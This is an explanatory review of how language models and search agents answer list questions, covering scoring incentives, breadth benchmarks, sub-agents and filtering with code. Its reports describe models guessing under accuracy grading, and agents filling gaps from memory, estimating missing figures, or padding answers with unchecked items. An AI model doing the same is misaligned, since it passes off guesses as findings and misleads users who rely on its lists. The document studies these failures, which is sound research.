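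Evidence from outside the model is stronger. *CMASS* (2026), a set of search tests, treats an answer set as complete if a document gives the whole list or its size, or if someone has checked every member of a fixed domain. Otherwise, it requires a recorded search that finds no further members and leaves no plausible candidate unresolved. The paper says that meeting this last requirement does not prove the search was exhaustive.

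### Why models guess

A model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading discourages this. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Comparing the answers would have revealed the model's uncertainty.

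The first part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong at this stage.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its doubts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few extra tests for false statements won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They made the case again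 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. With a three-point penalty, it should be more than 75 percent sure.

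Good evidence shows that models respond to such incentives. When Epoch AI told models that guessing carried no penalty, refusals on SimpleQA Verified almost disappeared. Training can also encourage models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for "I don't know" and reports far fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can choose their own training rewards, which weakens the claim that public benchmarks must change first. Claude Opus 4, for example, often declined to answer on SimpleQA Verified, even though this lowered its accuracy.

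Partial credit doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the benchmark WildBench uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with small fabrications.

A different objection is that many errors are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model can be confident in a wrong answer, as when it repeats a popular misconception. No penalty for wrong answers will make a model withhold an answer in which it is fully confident. The paper adds that an answer marked wrong may be valid but missing from the answer key. Keys for list questions often have gaps, so a heavier penalty would also deduct more points for some correct answers.

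In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o was instructed to abstain when evidence was lacking. This stopped the model from answering questions it should have declined, but it also led the model to decline 10 percent of those it could have answered.

### Whether to include a doubtful title

When a question asks for a list, a model can abstain on one item and still answer the rest. Suppose the correct list has three novels. The model is certain of two, and its candidate for the third is right with probability $p$.

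| Score | Leave it out | Include it and be right | Include it and be wrong | Including it pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Never |
| Completeness | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | $p > 0$ |
| F1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | $p > 0.40$ |
| All-correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | $p > 0$ |

Completeness and the all-correct score reward guessing, just as accuracy does on a single-answer benchmark. Precision alone rewards leaving out any doubtful answer. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) criticizes early tests of long answers because they mostly measured precision and could not reliably detect incomplete responses.

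F1 falls in between, and its threshold follows a simple rule. Suppose a list of $m$ items has $h$ correct ones and the answer set has $n$, so that the current score is $F = 2h/(m+n)$. Adding the doubtful item changes the expected score to $2(h+p)/(m+n+1)$, which is higher when

$$p > \frac{h}{m+n} = \frac{F}{2}$$

Adding an answer raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so the threshold never exceeds 50 percent. F1 therefore encourages guessing more when the list is worse. At an F1 of 0.365, GPT-5.4's closed-book average on ListQA, adding a title with a one-in-five chance of being right would raise the expected score. If a model has no answer it is sure of, $F$ is 0 and any guess that might be right raises the expected score, so F1 rewards guessing just as accuracy does.

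This rule assumes that the size of the answer set is fixed. But the model may be certain of two novels and not know whether the candidate is a third or the set has only two. Leaving the candidate out might then give a perfect list, so the F1 threshold rises to 50 percent.

Liu and Wang's stricter training reward subtracts 0.6 points for every claim and adds 1 point for each correct one, so a claim is worth making only if it is more than 60 percent likely to be right, regardless of the rest of the answer. They chose 0.6 because it gave the best balance of accuracy and recall in their tests. A lawyer looking for every relevant document would probably want a much lower threshold, and someone quoting the list in print a higher one.

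None of the scores in the table gives a model credit for warning that its list may be incomplete. A model that lists two novels and adds that there may be a third gets the same F1 as one that presents the two as complete.

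## What search and supplied documents fix

When researchers put an author's catalog or the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt, models found far more of the correct items. But the researchers had already found the source. A search agent, a model that can run web searches and open pages, has to find its own sources, and often no single page has the whole answer.

Current agents find most of what they are asked for but rarely finish a large table without a mistake. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such tables. On OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that sells access to many models, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 84.0 on individual cells as of August 2026 but got only 21 percent of the tables completely right.

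### How a search agent answers a list query

One WideSearch question asks for every abortion clinic that operated in California during 2024 within 65 miles of a certain street in Fresno, leaving out any that closed that year. It also asks for each clinic's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. To answer it, an agent has to:

1. Split the query into searches. The radius takes in several towns, so a search for clinics in Fresno isn't enough.
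2. Find candidates in directories and on other pages.
3. Collect the details of each clinic, which may be on separate pages.
4. Check each clinic's location and whether it stayed open.
5. Merge duplicates, such as one clinic listed under two names.
6. Decide that more searching would add nothing.

The reference table has six clinics. In a run limited to one round of searching, a model listed three, all in Fresno, and missed the ones in Madera, Merced and Tulare. It also gave the wrong Saturday hours for one clinic. The model probably missed the other three clinics because it searched only for Fresno.

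Wong and colleagues read agents' records and often found this failure. Agents also gave up after one unsuccessful search, misread pages they found, and filled gaps from memory when a search returned nothing.

Gupta and colleagues describe failures at later steps in DeepSearchQA. One question asks which of a group of EU countries moved the least freight. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent identified the right countries but couldn't find all the figures, so it estimated them and got the ranking wrong. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped.

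Another question asks which botanists with papers in the Sherardian Library were never Sherardian Professor. GPT-5 Pro found the full list of botanists but did not filter it correctly. Gupta and colleagues call this a failure to stop, but it looks more like a failure to exclude items, because the model already had the right candidates. These are individual cases, and DeepSearchQA scores only the final list, so its results can't show which step fails most often.

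### Depth and breadth

Many tests of search agents, such as OpenAI's BrowseComp, measure depth. The agent has to combine several clues to find one obscure answer, which it can then usually confirm from a few pages. A breadth test asks for every member of a set. Each fact may be easy to find, but it is hard to confirm that the list is complete.

Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2.6* gives scores on both kinds of test. Accuracy on DeepSearchQA is presumably the share of questions with fully correct answers.

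| Model | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA, accuracy | DeepSearchQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 63.7 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 60.2 | 81.9 |

The four models are within about three points of each other on BrowseComp but almost 23 points apart in accuracy on DeepSearchQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score on BrowseComp and the lowest accuracy on DeepSearchQA. If the figures are comparable, the single-answer test misses a large difference in how reliably these models produce complete lists.

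The DeepSearchQA scores may not be fully comparable. According to a note in *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot took its rivals' scores from a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Differences in search tools and token budgets could explain part of the gap. In January 2026, Gupta and colleagues found Claude 4.5 Opus fully correct on only 24.0 percent of questions. A rise to 80.6 percent in the next version is probably too large to come from the model alone, which suggests that testing conditions matter.

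The top F1 on DeepSearchQA has also risen, from 81.9 in January to 92.5, which is above the 90 percent that some researchers treat as a sign of saturation. Accuracy still has room to improve.

### When the documents are not enough

QAMPARI (2022) and QUEST (2023), which predate search agents, asked systems to retrieve sets of answers from Wikipedia. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) found that a question needs an average of 13.0 pages in QAMPARI and 10.5 in QUEST. Their own benchmark, *MoNaCo*, has 1,315 questions that need an average of 43.3 pages each.

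To get realistic questions, Wolfson and colleagues asked crowd workers to write what a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, would want to know. One question asks which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients. The answer is a single category, but the question contains a large list query, because finding the answer means listing the laureates and looking up where they were born, which takes 871 pages.

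When 15 models answered from memory, OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1, 61.2, and a perfect score on 38.7 percent of questions. Wolfson and colleagues also gave two other models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all the documents they needed. Their F1 scores rose by about 10 points, but only to about 59. The gain was much smaller than in ListQA, where one page was enough, probably in large part because the models had to combine facts from dozens of pages. The two models given documents date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

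When the system had to find the documents itself, scores fell by more than 12 points compared with answering from memory. Wolfson and colleagues used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and put the top 20 results into the prompt. Scores fell even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant documents. One plausible reason is that the models relied on the partial evidence in the documents and used less of what they already knew.

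MoNaCo also shows that answers become less complete as lists get longer. Wolfson and colleagues gave GPT-4o 8,549 simpler list questions, created as steps toward the main ones, to answer from memory. Its precision stayed between 75 and 80 percent, but its recall dropped sharply as the number of correct answers grew. A longer list does not by itself lower average recall, so the model must have been less likely to name each item on the longer lists, perhaps because they contain more obscure items.

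### Cells, rows and whole tables

For WideSearch, Wong and colleagues adapted 200 real user queries, half in English and half in Chinese. They dropped any question that a model could answer fully from memory, and any that a person could finish in under 10 minutes or with fewer than 10 web pages. On a sample of 100 tasks, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 pages.

The benchmark has three main scores. Item F1 gives credit for each correct cell, row F1 gives credit for a row only if every cell in it is right, and the success rate counts only perfect tables. All figures in the next table are percentages. OpenRouter doesn't report row scores.

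| System | Year | Item F1 | Row F1 | Perfect tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 84.0 | | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 83.4 | | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 77.1 | | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 68.2 | | 20.2 |
| OpenAI o3 with sub-agents | 2025 | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1 |
| One person working alone | 2025 | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0 |

The o3 result was the best in the original 2025 *WideSearch* paper. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the best system completed 7 percent of tables. According to a third-party summary of the paper, that system was GPT-5 working with sub-agents.

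The best 2026 models are about level with one person working alone. The human figure is rough because ten people did only two tables each, so 20 percent is four tables. OpenRouter ran the two GPT-5.6 configurations in the table on only 100 of the 200 questions. Which 100 it used could matter a lot, since the Chinese reference tables average about 2,000 facts and the English ones about 940. The questions are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. But OpenRouter let the models read only excerpts from search results, which probably lowered their scores.

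Wong and colleagues write that several people who cross-check each other's work can get close to 100 percent, given enough time. This is true almost by definition, because the reference tables came from the same kind of cross-checking. It shows the tasks are possible, but it isn't an independent measure of how well a team would do.

The gap between item scores and perfect tables is largely due to the length of the lists. One question asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and its table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. A system that got each cell right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, would have about a 7 percent chance ($0.999^{2665}$) of producing a perfect table.

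Real errors cluster in some of the tables. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete 21% of the tables with an item F1 of 84. The tables it got wrong must have averaged about 80 on item F1, since $(84 - 21)/0.79 \approx 80$. For Claude Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 60. The two models complete about the same share of tables, but a user would have much more to fix in the tables Claude got wrong.

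Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's limit from 1 to 25 search turns increased its item F1 from 79.8 to 84.0 and its share of perfect tables from 13 to 21 percent, while the cost per question rose from $0.26 to $0.83. With 100 questions, each success rate has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so the gain in perfect tables is uncertain.

Repeated attempts raise the best score more than they help a user. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, up to 128 times on each question and kept its best result. Item F1 reached almost 80, but the model produced a perfect table on fewer than 20 percent of questions. They also needed the reference table to identify the best attempt, which a user wouldn't have.

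### Right members, wrong details

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) separates finding the members of a set from filling in their details. The benchmark has 228 tables on Korean subjects such as elections, dynasties and sports seasons. One table lists the winner in each of 17 provinces in two local elections, along with the winner's party, age and vote share, and the turnout. The election results are on one page, but the ages are in separate biographies.

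In Ko-WideSearch, item F1 measures whether the agent listed the right members, not whether it filled in each cell correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 on item F1 and 53.7 on complete rows, and 19.3 percent of its tables were perfect. Claude Opus 4.7 got the set of members substantially wrong in only 18 percent of tables. In another 66 percent, it got the members essentially right but had at least one wrong cell.

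Longer tables weren't clearly harder. Across all agents, row F1 was 35.4 for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31.2 for 16 to 30, and 35.0 for longer ones. Length may still have an effect, because the longest tables are often sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically. Scores fell more clearly when tables had more columns and each row combined two things, such as a province and an election.

Jeong concludes that more searching doesn't make tables more complete, partly because the agents that searched most scored lowest. Qwen3.6 35B made 66 tool calls per table and had a row F1 of 16.2, while GPT-5.5 made 33 and had 53.7. But this compares different models, and a weak model may search more because it is struggling. OpenRouter's results for a single model suggest that extra searches help a little.

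Some of the cells marked wrong may be errors in the answer key, because an automated process built the reference tables and a native speaker checked only a sample. Strict matching explains little of the gap between member and row scores. When Jeong used a second model to accept differently worded answers for nine of the agents, row F1 rose by at most 4.9 points.

Agents seem to have little trouble producing candidates when the set has a clear boundary and someone has already published it, as with the winners of an election. Candidates are much harder to produce from the document collections of Zhang and colleagues. For example, nobody has published a list of the papers in a collection that report kidney injury as a drug reaction, so the agent has to build the list from the papers themselves.

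### Parallel sub-agents

A single agent working on a large table has to keep hundreds of facts in one long context. Alternatively, a lead agent can split the query, give each part to a sub-agent with its own context, and combine the results. Sub-agents mostly help produce and check candidates, because each one has fewer to handle. The lead agent still has to merge duplicates and decide when the search is complete.

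Wong and colleagues tested seven models with and without sub-agents. Sub-agents raised item F1 for all seven, by 3.0 to 6.8 points, but changed the share of perfect tables by less than two points. With sub-agents, the models also ran roughly two to four times as many searches, so some of the gain may come from searching more, which a single agent could also do.

*SearchOS-V1* (2026), a more elaborate system of cooperating agents, mainly improves coverage. Its item recall on WideSearch was 79.7 percent, against 74.2 for the next best system tested. Its precision was almost the same as its closest rival's, at 83.9 percent against 83.8.

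Training can also make small models better at dividing up work. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 broad search tasks to train a model with 4 billion parameters to act as both lead agent and sub-agents. It reached an item F1 of 40.0 on WideSearch, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model with 671 billion parameters, working as a single agent. That is less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The small model's score kept rising as the researchers added sub-agents.

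### Filtering with code

An agent can also write a program to do the filtering, which works well when the constraint is exact and the data are already in a table. For example, a program can select every country in the table with between one and two million people without missing any, because it applies the same test to every row, however long the table is.

However, many constraints depend on meaning. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 290,956 pairs, each with a passage and a statement, and asked them to find every statement that contradicts its passage. GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 of the pairs, wrote rules based on negations, numbers, actions and dates, and ran them over the whole collection. After several rounds of refinement, it returned 3,260 pairs. Of these, 2,057 (63 percent) were correct, but they made up only 18 percent of the contradictions in the collection.

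Claude Opus 5.5 divided the same collection into 179 parts and had sub-agents read them. It found 80 percent of the contradictions, with 55 percent precision. The next table gives averages over all ten tasks in the benchmark.

| Agent | Main method | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Rules written as code | $36 | 64.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-6-Astra | Rules written as code | $173 | 65.0 | 69.6 |
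| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reading by sub-agents | $317 | 60.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Reading every document | $29 | 43.5 | 80.8 |

For the agents that used rules, the losses came mainly from documents they never read. When most of a relevant document's text had appeared in an agent's context, the agent returned that document 91 percent of the time. On the contradiction task and two legal tasks, the agents had never seen 84 to 98 percent of the documents they missed.

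The rules failed because they tested something easier than the actual constraint. In one task, agents had to find programs that a coding contest had rejected. GPT-6.1-Sol ran each program on the problem's sample inputs, but 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed those samples and failed only on hidden tests, and the agent missed 197 of them. In another task, GPT-6-Astra discarded claims whose words matched the evidence. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings, but both numbers were in the evidence, so the rule treated the claim as true.

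Agents can also use code to run searches. In *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026), agents that did this succeeded on 81.5 percent of questions on InfoSeek-Eval, compared with 77.5 percent for agents that only wrote search queries. They also had 28 percent fewer tokens to process in their final step, on average. On a version of BrowseComp, they found 56.9 percent of the supporting documents, compared with 52.4 percent. This is good evidence that using code reduces the number of tokens agents must process, but a 4.5-point gain in documents found doesn't show that it makes long lists complete.

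### Finding first and pruning afterwards

Including an item and rejecting it call for different levels of caution. An agent can therefore collect candidates generously in one pass and remove the wrong ones in another. If the first pass finds a share $R_1$ of the right items and the second keeps a share $R_2$ of those, then

$$\text{recall} = R_1 \times R_2$$

The pruning pass can raise precision, but it can never bring back an item that the first pass missed. Chain-of-verification has the same limitation.

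Claude Opus 5.5 skipped most of the pruning on the contradiction task. Its sub-agents marked 5,161 pairs as uncertain. Claude looked at 30 of them and then included all 5,161 in its answer, which raised its recall but lowered its precision.

Filtering too strictly has the opposite effect and leaves out relevant papers. When looking for papers that report certain drug reactions, Claude screened the collection by keyword, then had sub-agents rate how likely each remaining paper was to qualify, and kept those rated above a cutoff. Of the 232 relevant papers it missed, 196 had passed the keyword screen but fallen below the cutoff. A lower cutoff would have recovered some of them but let in more papers that didn't qualify.

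The sub-agents also need to know roughly how common right answers are. On a set of medical notes, Claude told them to expect errors in about half, but only 3.8 percent contained one. The sub-agents found almost every error (96.7 percent recall), but about half of the notes in the final answer contained no errors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a cheaper combination, in which GPT-6-Luna reads everything and a stronger model checks what it selects. They did not test this, but their figures can be used to estimate the result. About 5 percent of the documents are relevant, so with Luna's average recall of 80.8 percent and precision of 43.5 percent, the stronger model would read only about 9 percent of a collection ($0.05 \times 0.808 / 0.435$). If it judged Luna's selections as well as the agents judged small samples in which half the documents were relevant, the final F1 would be over 80, well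 above that of any agent tested. This estimate is optimistic, because the wrong documents that Luna selects will be harder to reject than random ones. Recall would also stay below 81 percent, because the stronger model would not see the relevant documents that Luna missed.

### Missing and conflicting sources

None of these methods can find an item that is missing from every available source. When Wolfson and colleagues paid people to answer about 90,800 simple questions using Wikipedia, 4.5 percent of the questions had no answer there. A typical MoNaCo question depends on the answers to 23 such questions. If the gaps fell at random, about two thirds of questions that size would have at least one gap ($1 - 0.955^{23} \approx 0.65$). Gaps probably cluster in obscure subjects, so the true share should be lower.

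Breadth tests reveal little about how agents handle sources that disagree, because their makers try to remove such cases. Jeong looked up each detail a second time and dropped any column where the two sets of values didn't match. Wong and colleagues accepted only questions whose answers are stable and don't depend on place or point of view. These choices make scoring fair, but people who ask for lists can't drop the columns where sources disagree.

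Some disagreements are only differences in format, which a program can resolve. Jeong's first comparison method treated "12,742 km" and "12742" as different values, and a better method fixed this. Other conflicts arise because sources describe different dates. Wolfson and colleagues expect the answers to 16 percent of their questions to change every year, and the answers to another 34 percent to change every few years. Jeong handles this by putting a date in the question, for example by asking how many aircraft each Korean low-cost airline operated as of June 2026.

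DeepSearchQA's questions often name a source, which makes clear which figure to use when sources conflict. But if the named source omits an item, that item is left off the list even if it meets every condition.
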